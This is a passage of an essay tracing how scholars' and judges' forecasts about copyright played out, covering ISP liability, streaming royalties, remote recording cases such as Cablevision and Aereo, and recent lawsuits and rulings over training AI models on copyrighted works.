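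Her concurrence predicts that the ruling will leave internet providers little reason to adopt policies of disconnecting repeat infringers. In 1998 Congress protected providers from damages if they adopted such a policy, but a provider that faces no liability has little need for this protection. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability in Cox Communications* summarises the concern that copyright owners could be left with minimal recourse against large-scale infringement. The majority answered that the 1998 statute offers providers a defence and does not itself make them liable, a point Lunney had made in 2001.

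Sotomayor's reasoning about incentives is sound, but less than a year of experience is too little to test it. The best evidence on what copyright owners could lose comes from France, which passed a law in 2009 that threatened to suspend repeat infringers' internet connections. Danaher, Smith and two colleagues used data from the major record companies to compare iTunes sales in France with those in five other European countries. They estimated that the law raised song sales by 22.5 per cent and album sales by 25 per cent. Much of the increase came while politicians were still debating the law, before most of the warnings had gone out, so publicity may have mattered more than the threat. France dropped the suspension penalty in 2013.

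## Streaming and remote copying

Lawsuits and threats of disconnection made free copying riskier but didn't give listeners a better alternative. Paul Goldstein, a law professor at Stanford, had described one in 1994, five years before Napster opened. He imagined a "celestial jukebox", a vast store of music and films that people could call up over a network, paying each time they played something.

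### Goldstein's jukebox

*Is Spotify the Celestial Jukebox for Music?*, a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, quotes two forecasts from Goldstein's book *Copyright's Highway*. He expected the celestial jukebox to be running "sometime early in the twenty-first century". He also thought that a service that could charge for access and cut off people who did not pay would make bargaining so cheap that the perceived need for fair use should dissolve. Gordon's test for home taping had the same implication.

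Eugene Volokh of UCLA made a similar forecast in a 1995 law review article, "Cheap Speech and What It Will Do". According to an extract in Libertarian Guide's *Setting the Wayback Machine to 1995*, he predicted that listeners would choose from "close to the whole music library of the world" and that a CD-quality album would cost as little as $3 to $5.

Goldstein's date was about right. Rhapsody offered songs on demand to American subscribers from December 2001. The Swedish company Spotify launched in Europe in October 2008 and in the United States in July 2011. Few people in the music business predicted streaming so clearly. Mass Law Blog's *The Celestial Jukebox* (2025) compares Goldstein's forecast with one from David Bowie, who said in 2002 that he was confident copyright would no longer exist in ten years.

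Goldstein wrongly predicted that listeners would pay for each play. They pay a flat monthly fee or listen to advertisements instead, because one more play costs the service almost nothing to deliver and people dislike being charged for each use. Services still count every play to divide the money among record companies.

### Samuelson and Litman on a locked culture

Other law professors expected much the same system and dreaded it. Pamela Samuelson's *The Copyright Grab*, a 1996 article for *Wired*, attacked a white paper on digital copyright by Bruce Lehman, the Clinton administration's patent commissioner. She argued that its proposals would work together. If the temporary copy made in a computer's memory counted as a copy, copyright owners would control reading on a screen. If forwarding a file counted as copying, nobody could lend or resell one. If fair use ended wherever a licence was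 for sale, people would have to pay to copy even a paragraph. Tracking software and digital locks would enforce the rules, and internet providers would police their customers. She predicted that the network would be open "only on a pay-per-use basis".

Lehman suggested that publishers would lower their prices if they could charge for every use, perhaps to a dollar per use instead of $10 for a printed copy. Samuelson noted that the white paper contained no such promise, and recalled what the first publishers had done with their monopolies. She also mentioned evidence against her own warning, which was that software companies had once sold copy-protected programs but gave up the protection after customers hated it.

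In *Digital Copyright*, first published in 2001, Jessica Litman (2006) warned that digital technology allowed copyright owners to monitor and meter what people read and heard. In a 2005 afterword, she described two possible futures. In the worse one, anybody who wanted to read or listen in secret would have to find an old analogue copy in a library. She also expected most people to keep ignoring a law that made no sense to them, and thought copyright owners might then have to accept a more reasonable one.

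Congress did not pass Lehman's bill in 1996, but it banned breaking digital locks two years later. Techdirt's *A Look Back At Some Prescient Predictions On Copyright* concluded in 2009 that Samuelson's fears had proved justified. That conclusion fairly describes the statute, but the effects on readers and listeners have been more mixed.

- **Locks.** In 2005 the record company Sony BMG had to recall millions of CDs because they secretly installed copy-protection software on buyers' computers. By 2009 the big companies were letting Amazon and Apple sell songs without locks, much as the software makers had backed down earlier. Streaming brought the locks back, since a subscriber's saved songs stop playing when the subscription ends.
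- **Resale.** In 2018 a federal appeals court ruled against ReDigi, a marketplace for second-hand iTunes files, because moving a file to a new owner made a new copy. Samuelson had objected to exactly this reasoning in the white paper.
- **Monitoring.** Streaming services log every song a customer plays, partly to pay royalties and partly to recommend more music.
- **Fair use.** In 2015 another appeals court held that Google could scan library books without permission to build a searchable index, a dispute that Litman had discussed in her afterword. Fair use survived, although publishers had argued that Google needed a licence.
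- **Price.** Spotify charged American subscribers $9.99 a month from 2011 until 2023. That was less than the price of one CD album, for access to tens of millions of songs.

Copyright owners got most of the control that Samuelson and Litman warned about, but in music they used it to sell unlimited listening cheaply. The warnings were more accurate for books. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of *Nineteen Eighty-Four* from customers' Kindles after a dispute over rights, and many publishers sell libraries e-book licences that expire after two years.

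### Lessig's ten years

Lessig took a different view in *Free Culture* in 2004. He wrote that file sharing was addictive because it was the easiest way to get a wide range of music, but that in ten years it would no longer be the easiest. Once people were connected everywhere, on every device, they would find it easier to subscribe to a service than to manage a collection of files. Lessig had little evidence, but he chose it well. Japanese mobile phone users were already paying for streamed music that they could have got free as MP3s, and Apple's iTunes store was selling well. He concluded that legislators should not write permanent rules for a technology that was about to disappear.

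His deadline was 2014. The market research firm NPD estimated that 33 million Americans downloaded music from file-sharing networks in 2005, the peak year, and 21 million in 2012. The United States had fewer than 8 million paid subscriptions in 2014, but more than 60 million within five years. He was right about the direction of the change and its cause, and his timing was only a few years early.

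Legal enforcement, as well as convenience, probably helped streaming grow. Adrian Adermon and Che-Yuan Liang studied a Swedish law of April 2009 that made it easier to identify file-sharers. In the first six months, internet traffic fell by about 16 per cent and music sales rose by more than a third, though most of the effect then wore off. Spotify was six months old at the time and Sweden was its home market, so the law had probably scared some of its early customers away from file-sharing.

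### The levy plans

Other scholars studied the same file-sharing networks and concluded that selling licences to listeners could not be relied on. Neil Netanel's *Impose a Noncommercial Use Levy to Allow Free P2P File-Swapping and Remixing* (2002), a draft of an article published the following year, started from an estimate that people had exchanged 5.16 billion audio files in 2001. Netanel, then at the University of Texas, argued that controlling this would be prohibitively costly because every user was a potential infringer. He rejected both "digital abandon", in which owners got nothing for private copying, and "digital lock-up", in which they controlled every use.

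He proposed a levy on products and services that file sharing made more valuable, such as internet access, CD burners and MP3 players. The suppliers and the copyright owners would negotiate the rate, with arbitration if they could not agree. A tracking system would divide the money according to how often people downloaded and used each work. In return, anyone could share and remix music and films for non-commercial purposes.

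Fisher (2004), in *Promises to Keep*, went further. William Fisher of Harvard wanted to replace much of copyright in music and film with payments from taxes, shared out according to how often people played each recording. His estimate for the first year went like this:

1. American record companies took in about $7.35 billion in 2000. Fisher assumed that free copying would cost them 20 per cent, or $1.47 billion.
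2. They would save $221 million on making and shipping discs and $145 million on royalties to music publishers, which left a loss of $1.104 billion.
3. Music publishers would lose $153 million. Film studios would lose $479 million, on a guess of 5 per cent. The total came to $1.736 billion.
4. Running costs would take a fifth of the money collected. With that and inflation added, the government needed $2.389 billion, or $27 for each of the 87 million households that paid federal income tax.

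Fisher expected the losses to grow, perhaps eventually towards 100 per cent. Replacing the whole $7.35 billion would have cost each of those households about $84, before counting the companies' savings or any compensation to the film studios. He preferred an income tax for its efficiency, but recognised that voters would ask why their taxes were paying for misogynist rap and pornography. *Copyright reconsidered*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology, found Fisher's comparison of remedies considerably weaker than the book's opening chapters.

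Congress never adopted such a plan. France came closest in December 2005, when the National Assembly voted by 30 to 28, late at night in a nearly empty chamber, to legalise file sharing in return for a fee, but it reversed itself three months later, so nobody can test the prediction that a levy would have paid artists fairly.

Netanel and Fisher, who based their levy plans on this forecast, were right that copyright owners could not suppress private copying at a reasonable cost, but wrong to infer that ordinary licensing could not sustain the music business. The inference looked sound for years. Jonathan Handel, an entertainment lawyer, wrote in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2009) that the value of films, music and other content was "being driven towards zero". He described the recent past accurately, and American music revenue kept falling for another five years. Lessig supported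 a temporary levy that would lapse if the market recovered, and his has held up best of the levy proposals.

### How a subscription is divided

A streaming service needs permission for both the recording and the song. In the United States, an on-demand service negotiates with each record company for the recordings, and any company can refuse. Internet radio stations, whose listeners can't pick a particular track, get a compulsory licence instead. For songs, on-demand services also rely partly on a compulsory licence, which descends from the two-cent licence of 1909. A 2018 law turned it into a single blanket licence, and the headline rate for 2023 to 2027 is a little over 15 per cent of the service's revenue.

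Suppose a service has 1,000 subscribers who each pay $10 a month and together play a million tracks. The shares below are typical and rounded.

1. The service collects $10,000 and keeps $3,000.
2. Record companies get $5,500 for the recordings, and songwriters and their publishers get $1,500. Each play therefore earns 0.55 cents for the recording and 0.15 cents for the song.
3. A folk singer whose tracks people played 10,000 times earns $55 for her record company. If her contract gives her 25 per cent, her share is $13.75, which the company keeps until it has recovered her advance.
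4. One subscriber, Anna, listened to nothing but this singer, 100 times. Those plays brought in 55 cents. The other $4.95 that Anna paid towards recordings went to musicians she never played, because heavier users were listening to them.

Some musicians want streaming services to divide each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber plays. In 2021 France's national music centre used listening data to estimate that, under this system, the ten biggest artists would have lost about 17 per cent of their royalties. Artists outside the top 10,000 would have gained about 5 per cent on average, which for most of them meant at most a few euros a year.

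Streaming services usually pay rights holders much as Fisher proposed, by dividing a common pool according to share of plays. The main difference is that subscribers and companies determine the size of the pool, whereas Fisher would have had the Copyright Office set it.

### Revenue, sales and piracy

The table uses the RIAA's estimates of American spending on recorded music, converted to 2024 prices with the consumer price index.

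| Year | Revenue in billions of dollars | In 2024 prices | Streaming's share | Paid subscriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 14.6 | 27.5 | None | None |
| 2014 | 6.7 | 8.9 | 27% | Under 8 million |
| 2019 | 11.1 | 13.6 | 79% | 60 million |
| 2024 | 17.7 | 17.7 | 84% | 100 million |

Revenue roughly doubled in real terms between 2014 and 2024, but was still about 36 per cent below its 1999 level. Because the population had grown, spending per person was down by nearly half. The world figures look similar. IFPI, the record companies' international trade body, reported revenue of $29.6 billion in 2024, when 752 million people used paid subscriptions. Its figure for 1999 is more than $22 billion, or over $40 billion in 2024 prices. Headlines about record revenue are not adjusted for inflation, although 1999 is a high baseline because the CD boom made it an unusually good year.

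Streaming might have earned this money by taking it from paid downloads. Joel Waldfogel, who had measured the quality of music after Napster, and Luis Aguiar compared Spotify use with digital sales and illegal downloading between 2013 and 2015. They estimated that every 137 additional streams displaced one sale of a track. Record companies received about 82 cents for a sale and 0.7 cents for a stream, or about 96 cents for 137 streams, so the gain and the loss roughly cancelled out. Streaming also displaced piracy, as Lessig had expected, although this brought in little extra revenue at the time.

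The study's data run from 2013 to 2015 and end just as subscriptions took off. They don't cover the later growth, which came largely from people who had been spending little or nothing on music. The study remains the best evidence on displacement because it compares streaming directly with sales and piracy rather than relying on a general rise in revenue.

### Musicians' pay

In 2021 a committee of British MPs called for a "complete reset" of music streaming, saying that performers received pitiful returns. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces British competition law, then studied the market and reported in November 2022. It calculated that a million streams a month would earn an artist around £12,000 a year, or about a tenth of a penny a play. Fewer than one artist in a hundred reached that level, and the top 0.4 per cent of artists accounted for more than 60 per cent of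 streams.

The CMA did not find that record companies or streaming services were making substantial excess profits, so it doubted that more competition would free up much money for musicians. Some terms had improved. The average royalty rate in the major companies' contracts rose from 19.7 per cent in 2012 to 23.3 per cent in 2021, and the share of streaming revenue going to songs rose from 8 per cent in 2008 to 15 per cent. But subscription prices had fallen by more than a fifth in real terms since 2009, and the number of artists releasing music on the services had grown from about 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, so the revenue was divided among many more people.

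The CMA examined whether competition worked, a narrower question than whether musicians can make a living. A 2021 survey for the British government's Intellectual Property Office found that nearly half of respondents had earned less than £10,000 from music in 2019. Respondents chose to take part, and there is no comparable survey from 1999, so nobody can say how much of this is new. Most recording artists also earned little from CDs.

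The scholars said little about how music revenue would be divided. Goldstein, Samuelson and Litman wrote mainly about what owners could charge and what the public could do. Lessig and Fisher cared about paying artists, but they worried that the money would disappear. Much of it returned, and musicians and record companies now argue about how to divide it. In 2024 Spotify stopped paying recording royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in the previous year, which moved money towards better-known musicians. Services also have to decide how to treat AI-generated music.

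### Cablevision's remote recorder

A streaming service chooses and supplies its own library, so it plainly needs a licence. It was less clear whether companies that rented customers a machine in a distant building needed one. In 2006 the New York cable company Cablevision announced a digital recorder that it would keep on its own premises.

1. Cablevision split its television signal in two and sent one copy to customers' homes as usual.
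2. The second copy ran through temporary memory, which never held more than about a second of any programme.
3. If a customer had pressed "record" on the remote control, the system saved the programme to a part of a hard disk reserved for that customer.
4. When the customer pressed "play", the system sent that copy to that home only. A thousand customers who recorded the same episode had a thousand identical copies.

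Film studios and television networks sued Cablevision. They argued only that the company itself was copying and performing their programmes, and dropped any claim that it was responsible for its customers' copying. In exchange, Cablevision gave up the defence of fair use. The judges therefore did not need to consider market harm, and the forecasts appeared mainly in the arguments of the parties and their allies.

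The networks predicted that cable companies would use the recorder to offer something like video on demand without paying for it. Technology companies and civil liberties groups warned that a ruling against Cablevision would threaten any business that stored files for customers or briefly held data while passing it on.

Judge Denny Chin ruled for the networks in 2007, and the federal appeals court in New York reversed him in August 2008. The appeals court held that the momentary copies did not last long enough to count as copies under the law, and that the customer who pressed the button made the lasting ones. Playback was not a performance "to the public", because each transmission came from one customer's copy and went only to that customer.

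The court added that companies could not generally escape copyright by giving each subscriber a separate copy. When the networks asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, the government's lawyers advised against it but warned that some of the appeals court's reasoning could weaken copyright well beyond recorders. The Supreme Court turned the case down in June 2009, and the government's warning proved correct about three years later.

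Cablevision launched its recorder in 2010. Paid video on demand did not collapse, contrary to the networks' forecast, and licensed services such as Netflix grew quickly. This was a mild test of the forecast, because Cablevision's customers could record only channels they already paid for.

### Lerner's study of cloud investment

Josh Lerner of Harvard Business School tried to measure the benefit of the Cablevision ruling. In a 2011 paper, he compared venture capital investment in American and European cloud computing companies, which store and process customers' data on remote machines, before and after the August 2008 ruling. American investment rose relative to European investment, and he estimated that the ruling had led to $728 million to $1.3 billion in additional investment over two and a half years.

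The Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members included Google, paid for Lerner's work. That does not make his result wrong, and he is a leading scholar of venture capital. He and Greg Rafert later found that investment fell after French and German courts ruled against remote recording services, which supports the original result.

The ruling probably encouraged some investors, but the dollar figures are much less certain than they look. The ruling came six weeks before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, and the financial crisis affected American and European investors differently. Amazon had started renting out storage and computing power in 2006, and American companies were already ahead. Most cloud companies store customers' own documents and business records, so a dispute about television programmes probably mattered little to them. The ruling was also binding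 only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont.

### Aereo's antennas

Aereo opened in New York in 2012. Broadcast television was already free to anyone with an antenna, and Aereo rented its customers a remote one for about $8 a month. It kept thousands of antennas, each about the size of a small coin, in a building in Brooklyn. When a subscriber chose a programme, the system assigned her an antenna that nobody else was using, saved the broadcast in a folder reserved for her, and streamed it to her a few seconds behind the live signal.

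Aereo's engineers built the system around the Cablevision ruling, using one antenna and one copy per viewer so that no transmission would count as public. A single large antenna would have been far cheaper to run. The appeals court agreed in 2013 that the transmissions were not public. Chin, who had joined that court by then, dissented and called the system a sham.

Cable companies paid broadcasters about $3 billion a year for the right to carry their channels, and Aereo paid nothing. The broadcasters told the Supreme Court that the survival of free television was at stake, and an executive at Fox's parent company had threatened to turn Fox into a subscription channel. Aereo and its supporters replied that a ruling for the broadcasters would endanger cloud storage and billions of dollars of investment.

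The Supreme Court ruled six to three against Aereo in June 2014. Justice Breyer, who had worried in *Grokster* about discouraging inventors, wrote for the majority. Congress had changed the law in 1976 so that cable systems needed permission to relay broadcasts, and he thought Aereo was similar enough for the same rule to apply. He predicted that such a limited decision would not discourage other technologies. He left remote recorders and cloud storage for later cases, though he noted that people who use a remote service to store things they already own are in a different position.

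Justice Scalia dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito. He argued that Aereo did not perform anything, because the subscriber chose the programme and an automatic system responded. He compared Aereo to a copy shop that gives its customers a library card. He thought the majority's test, which was based on resemblance to a cable company, would cause confusion for years. He also argued that if Aereo had found a loophole, Congress should be the one to close it.

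In Aereo's case, Scalia wrote of both sides' forecasts, "We are in no position to judge the validity of those self-interested claims". He recalled that the Court had come within one vote of ruling against the video recorder in 1984, after the studios had made similarly dire predictions.

Aereo suspended its service three days after the ruling. It then asked to be treated as a cable company, which would have entitled it to a compulsory licence, but the Copyright Office refused. Aereo filed for bankruptcy that November with fewer than 100,000 subscribers. The broadcasters' forecast about Aereo cannot be tested, because the ruling removed the threat.

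Breyer's forecast has held up well for cloud storage, which kept growing. In January 2015 a federal judge in California cleared a satellite company's service that let customers watch their own recordings over the internet, and distinguished it from Aereo. Scalia was partly right to predict confusion, though it mostly affected services that relayed live television. A small company called FilmOn persuaded one federal judge that internet services could claim the cable licence, and an appeals court did not reverse that decision until 2017.

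The fees that cable and satellite companies paid broadcasters more than tripled between 2013 and 2019. Viewers still moved to streaming services that had bought licences. In May 2025, according to Nielsen, streaming accounted for 44.8 per cent of American television viewing, slightly more than broadcast and cable combined.

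## Lawsuits over AI training: the forecasts now being made

The justices in the Aereo case could ask whether a new service resembled a cable company, but judges have no comparison that close for programs that write, draw or compose after processing millions of existing works. Copyright owners have filed dozens of lawsuits over these programs. By late 2026 judges had ruled on only a handful, and they disagreed mainly about the programs' future effects.

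### Where the copying happens

A large language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text. Making and using one can involve copying at five points.

1. The developer collects text by downloading web pages, scanning books it has bought or taking books from pirate sites. Each file is a copy.
2. Engineers clean the files and split them into short pieces called tokens, making more copies as they go.
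3. In training, the model guesses each next token, and software adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to make the right guess likelier. The computer holds a copy of the passage while it does this.
4. The weights mostly capture patterns, but they can also store passages. A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that a Meta model, Llama 3.1 70B, had memorised nearly all of the first Harry Potter book but little of most other books they tested.
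5. A user asks for something and gets text that may repeat a passage, resemble one or share only its genre. Some chatbots also fetch a current web page and summarise it.

In the United States, AI developers rely on fair use. Most judges so far have accepted that training a chatbot serves a new purpose, which lawyers call a "transformative" use, so the argument has moved to market harm. Copyright owners allege three kinds. The first is substitution, in which AI output replaces a particular work. The second is lost licence fees, which the Texaco judges counted as a harm in 1994. The third is market dilution, in which AI output harms authors by flooding the market with competing works, even if it copies none of theirs.

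### Ross and the legal search engine

ROSS Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to sell lawyers a search engine that answered questions in plain language. Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, refused to license its content to a competitor. ROSS then bought about 25,000 training memos from a contractor. Each memo posed a legal question and gave passages from judicial opinions, labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's writers took many of the questions from Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law. ROSS's program returned passages from judicial opinions, which nobody owns, and wrote no text of its own.

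Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled in February 2025 that ROSS's copying of 2,243 Thomson Reuters headnotes was not fair use. In 2023 he had left market harm to a jury, because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to license headnotes for AI training and whether ROSS competed with Westlaw. By 2025, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, he was convinced that ROSS posed a direct threat. He also found that, whether or not Thomson Reuters had used the data itself, "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025).

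Evidence supported his first prediction, since ROSS advertised itself as a competitor to Westlaw at similar prices and some law firms had switched to it. The second is weaker because the judge counted lost licence sales as harm, though the owner had refused to sell ROSS a licence. Neither can be tested because ROSS closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit.

The federal appeals court in Philadelphia upheld the ruling in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* on 29 September 2026. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" and noted that ROSS's program was not generative AI. In April the same court had sided with UpCodes, a website that republished building standards. The law firm Sterne Kessler attributes that result to the standards body's failure to prove that UpCodes was taking its market.

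Interested groups read the September ruling in opposite ways. Madigan (2026), a lawyer for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argued in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the ruling is a bad sign for companies sued over generative AI. The Authors Alliance, which campaigns for wider access to writing, considered the decision a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). The ruling probably helps owners most where an AI product does the same job as the material it learned from. It offers less guidance on a chatbot that can write a romance, a tax letter and a computer program.

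### Alsup's schoolchildren

The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, in 2024. Anthropic had bought and scanned millions of printed books and downloaded more than seven million copies from pirate sites. Judge William Alsup ruled in San Francisco on 23 June 2025 that training on the books was fair use and, as Fortune (2025) reported, "exceedingly transformative". He also allowed Anthropic to scan the books it had purchased, but not to build a permanent library from pirated ones.

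The plaintiffs complained that Claude would produce works that competed with their books, but did not claim that it had given users copies of them. Alsup compared their complaint to objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well would cause "an explosion of competing works", which he thought was no concern of copyright law.

Alsup's only forecast here was that copies made for training would not displace demand for the authors' books in any way the law recognises. That last condition makes the forecast hard to test. He did not predict that AI would write few books, so a large number of them would not prove him wrong. One factual objection to his comparison with children is that a school spends years on each pupil, and few pupils become novelists, while millions of people can use one trained model at the same time. The law professor Robert Brauneis disputed the comparison between training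 authors and training machines in an article published the same year.

Anthropic still faced a trial over the pirated library and agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to AP (2026), the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and authors or publishers have claimed about 91 per cent of them.

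The settlement is weak evidence about market harm, because a court can award between $750 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of a lost sale. Anthropic therefore faced a minimum of about $360 million and a theoretical maximum of more than $70 billion. It paid to avoid that risk, and the training ruling stayed in place.

### Chhabria's flood

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another San Francisco judge, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case that thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates, had brought against Meta. He too found the training highly transformative, so, according to PayAuthors' *Kadrey v. Meta* (2026), the plaintiffs had to win decisively on market harm.

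The plaintiffs had argued that Meta's Llama model could reproduce parts of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees. Chhabria rejected the first argument because tests could not get Llama to produce more than about fifty words from any of the books. He rejected the second because he thought it was circular, as the Court of Claims had in the 1973 photocopying case. He then set out the argument he thought they should have made.

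1. A model trained on books lets one person produce competing books in a tiny fraction of the usual time.
2. Those books fill the market, and the authors whose work trained the model sell less.
3. Lower income gives people less reason to write.

Chhabria thought teaching children to write was "not remotely like" training a model. Unlike most forecasters in this history, he also specified which books he thought were vulnerable, namely ordinary romances and spy novels. He wrote that AI books would probably not hurt Agatha Christie's sales but might stop the next Agatha Christie from being noticed or earning enough to keep writing.

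He predicted that copyright owners with better evidence would often win, and that AI companies would then pay. He called it "ridiculous" to think that losing copyright cases would stop the technology, because the companies expected to earn billions or even trillions of dollars from it.

Meta won because the thirteen authors had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. The law professor Contreras (2026) put this down to "poor lawyering". In June 2026 the authors asked Judge Chhabria to let them appeal early, according to MediaPost's *Authors Seek To Appeal Pro-Meta Ruling Over AI Training* (2026). By the end of July there was no such appeal, and a trial was scheduled on other issues.

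The three steps in Chhabria's theory do not address whether the copying caused the authors' losses. Suppose AI romances take a tenth of every romance novelist's sales, and the model learned from 50,000 romances. Leaving out any one novel would not noticeably change what the model can write, so no single author can show that the copying of her book caused her loss. Judges can avoid this problem by asking what would happen if everyone copied, as the fourth factor already requires. Even then, the right comparison is with a model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright text, which might write passable romances too. If it did, the copying would not have caused the authors' losses.

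### Two government forecasts

The U.S. Copyright Office had endorsed market dilution six weeks earlier, in a report it released on 9 May 2025. Its lawyers expected thousands of AI-written romances to reduce sales of the human-written ones used in training, and AI music to take money from streaming royalty pools. They acknowledged that they were in "uncharted territory" and recommended leaving licensing to the market for the time being. President Trump's administration dismissed Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Office, the day after the report's release, and she was still contesting her removal in September 2026.

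On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department took the opposite side in the largest American case, in which authors and newspapers are suing OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. According to an account of the filing on the website of Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, the department argued that copyright protects expression and does not shield writers from competition. It gave the example of Joan Didion, who typed out Hemingway's stories as a teenager to learn how the sentences worked. The department said that under Chhabria's reasoning, Didion would have owed Hemingway money whenever she published.

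The department also predicted that a general duty to buy licences would weaken American companies against foreign ones, and that only the largest technology companies could afford to comply. It expected most of the money to subsidise "old mainstream media companies". These predictions match the administration's AI policy, so they belong with the warnings of interested parties. They also conflict with Chhabria's prediction that the companies would pay and carry on.

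### What the scholars expect

Sag largely agrees with the department. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), which he offered the New York court in October, he said he supported neither party and had no direct interest in the outcome. He sees no harm from substitution. He calls dilution speculative and argues that rights held by individual authors are a poor fit for a collective harm. He relies on earlier cases in which judges allowed copying by search engines, plagiarism detectors and programmers studying a rival's software, because the public never saw the copied expression. Edward Lee, another law professor, argues that nobody can own a genre, so losing sales to other books in the genre is not a copyright injury.

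Sag sets a limit that the government did not. He thinks training could not be fair use if the model produced infringing text in large volumes in ordinary use, as would a model trained only on the Harry Potter novels that reliably produced close imitations of them. He calls a model that reconstructs its training data "a catastrophically expensive photocopier", and so expects developers to avoid this in their own interest.

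Other scholars have long expected harm. Benjamin Sobel warned in 2017, five years before ChatGPT, that fair use law would either derail machine learning or leave the people whose work made it possible with nothing. In 2025, Jane Ginsburg, a copyright scholar at Columbia, ran an experiment with Tuhin Chakrabarty and Paramveer Dhillon. They asked trained writers and AI models to imitate fifty award-winning authors in short passages, and 159 readers compared the results without knowing who had written them. Expert readers strongly preferred the human writers when the models had only a prompt. After the researchers trained a model further on each author's complete works, the same experts preferred the AI for both style and quality. The further training and generating the passages typically cost $81 per author.

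This is the best evidence for Chhabria's first step, and it ties the gain to copying particular authors' books. But passages of up to 450 words are much easier to write than a novel, and readers in an experiment don't choose what to buy. The models most people use also haven't had this extra training on one author.

The two sides disagree most sharply about licensing. Copyright Alliance (2026) told the New York court that robust markets for training licences already exist and cited the Texaco ruling. Sag replies that the deals that made headlines cover a tiny share of the training data and that a system like ASCAP can handle millions of rights but not billions.

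Some deals are large. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. That year HarperCollins offered its authors a deal to license their books for three years at $5,000 a book, half of it for the author. In late 2025 the record companies Universal and Warner settled with the AI music service Udio and agreed to license their music to it, and Warner reached a similar agreement with Udio's rival Suno. But each of these sellers controls thousands of works, while the owner of a small website has no one to bargain for her.

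The Anthropic settlement is evidence for both sides. Anthropic paid for nearly half a million books. But the settlement list left out most of the seven million files the company had downloaded, because many were duplicates or had no timely copyright registration. Nobody claimed payment for about 9 per cent of the listed books, even at $3,000 each.

### New York and the cases still open

OpenAI, Microsoft and a group of news organisations each asked Judge Sidney Stein on 4 September 2026 to decide central questions without a trial, and the authors filed a motion of their own. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported that OpenAI found 24 verbatim reproductions in the output from 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken as input. One reproduction in more than 800,000 chats could still mean hundreds a day across ChatGPT, but that would hardly reduce a newspaper's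 sales. OpenAI's count also leaves out close paraphrases and summaries, which could matter more. The parties blacked out the traffic figures in the public versions of their filings.

The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, also accuses OpenAI and Microsoft of pirating books and trading them with each other "as currency". The case was still open when Sag offered his brief on 29 October.

Music publishers are suing Anthropic over song lyrics. The *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed in August, supports Anthropic's request for judgment. A hearing in a lawsuit over MosaicML's models was scheduled for 30 October before Judge Charles Breyer.

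### Munich and London

European judges have had less need to forecast, because their laws have no general fair use defence. They have mainly asked whether a model contains a copy.

GEMA, the German songwriters' society, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine songs from simple prompts. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, finding that the lyrics were "reproducibly included in the models" (translation by the website ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026). European law allows copying for the automated analysis of text. The judges reasoned that such analysis does not normally affect an author's market, but that storing whole lyrics in a model does.

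The photo agency Getty Images had lost most of its case against Stability AI in London a week earlier. Getty had dropped its main claim during the trial because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. The judge ruled that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy because its weights did not store the pictures, and later allowed Getty to appeal on that point.

The same Munich court ruled against Suno on 31 July 2026 over six songs. It compared the model to a compressed music file, which loses some detail but still contains the song. It also examined training in the United States and wrote thirty pages on American fair use, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges held that Suno had no lawful access to the songs because it had got round YouTube's download restrictions, and they ruled both the training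 and the output unlawful. Suno owes damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

### The first measurements

In a 2026 working paper, Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel found that the number of new books on Amazon roughly tripled between 2022 and 2025. The average new book attracted fewer readers than before. Titles a little below the top of each category did better than their predecessors, but the most popular ones did not. The increase confirms the first step of Chhabria's prediction, a flood of new books. Amazon had expected this, and in September 2023 it limited each self-publishing author to three new titles a day.

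Chhabria's second step looks much weaker so far. Americans bought between about 765 million and 790 million printed books each year from 2022 to 2024, with no clear trend. New novelists could still have lost sales, as he expected, while the total held steady. These figures also leave out e-books, which is how most self-published books are sold.

Freelancers have lost work since ChatGPT appeared. Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu compared about 1.4 million job advertisements on a global freelancing site before and after its release. Within eight months, advertisements for writing and coding had fallen by 21 per cent relative to jobs that need manual skills, and those for writing alone by about 30 per cent. Image generators reduced advertisements for graphic design and 3D modelling by 17 per cent. Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou found smaller effects on the site Upwork, where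 freelance writers got 2 per cent fewer jobs a month and earned about 5 per cent less, and people who sold images earned about 9 per cent less. The two results are consistent if many of the lost advertisements were for small or badly paid jobs.

These designs are good because each has a comparison group. But when a company stops hiring someone to write product descriptions, the writer loses demand for their labour, which copyright does not protect, rather than sales of a copyrighted work that the model copied.

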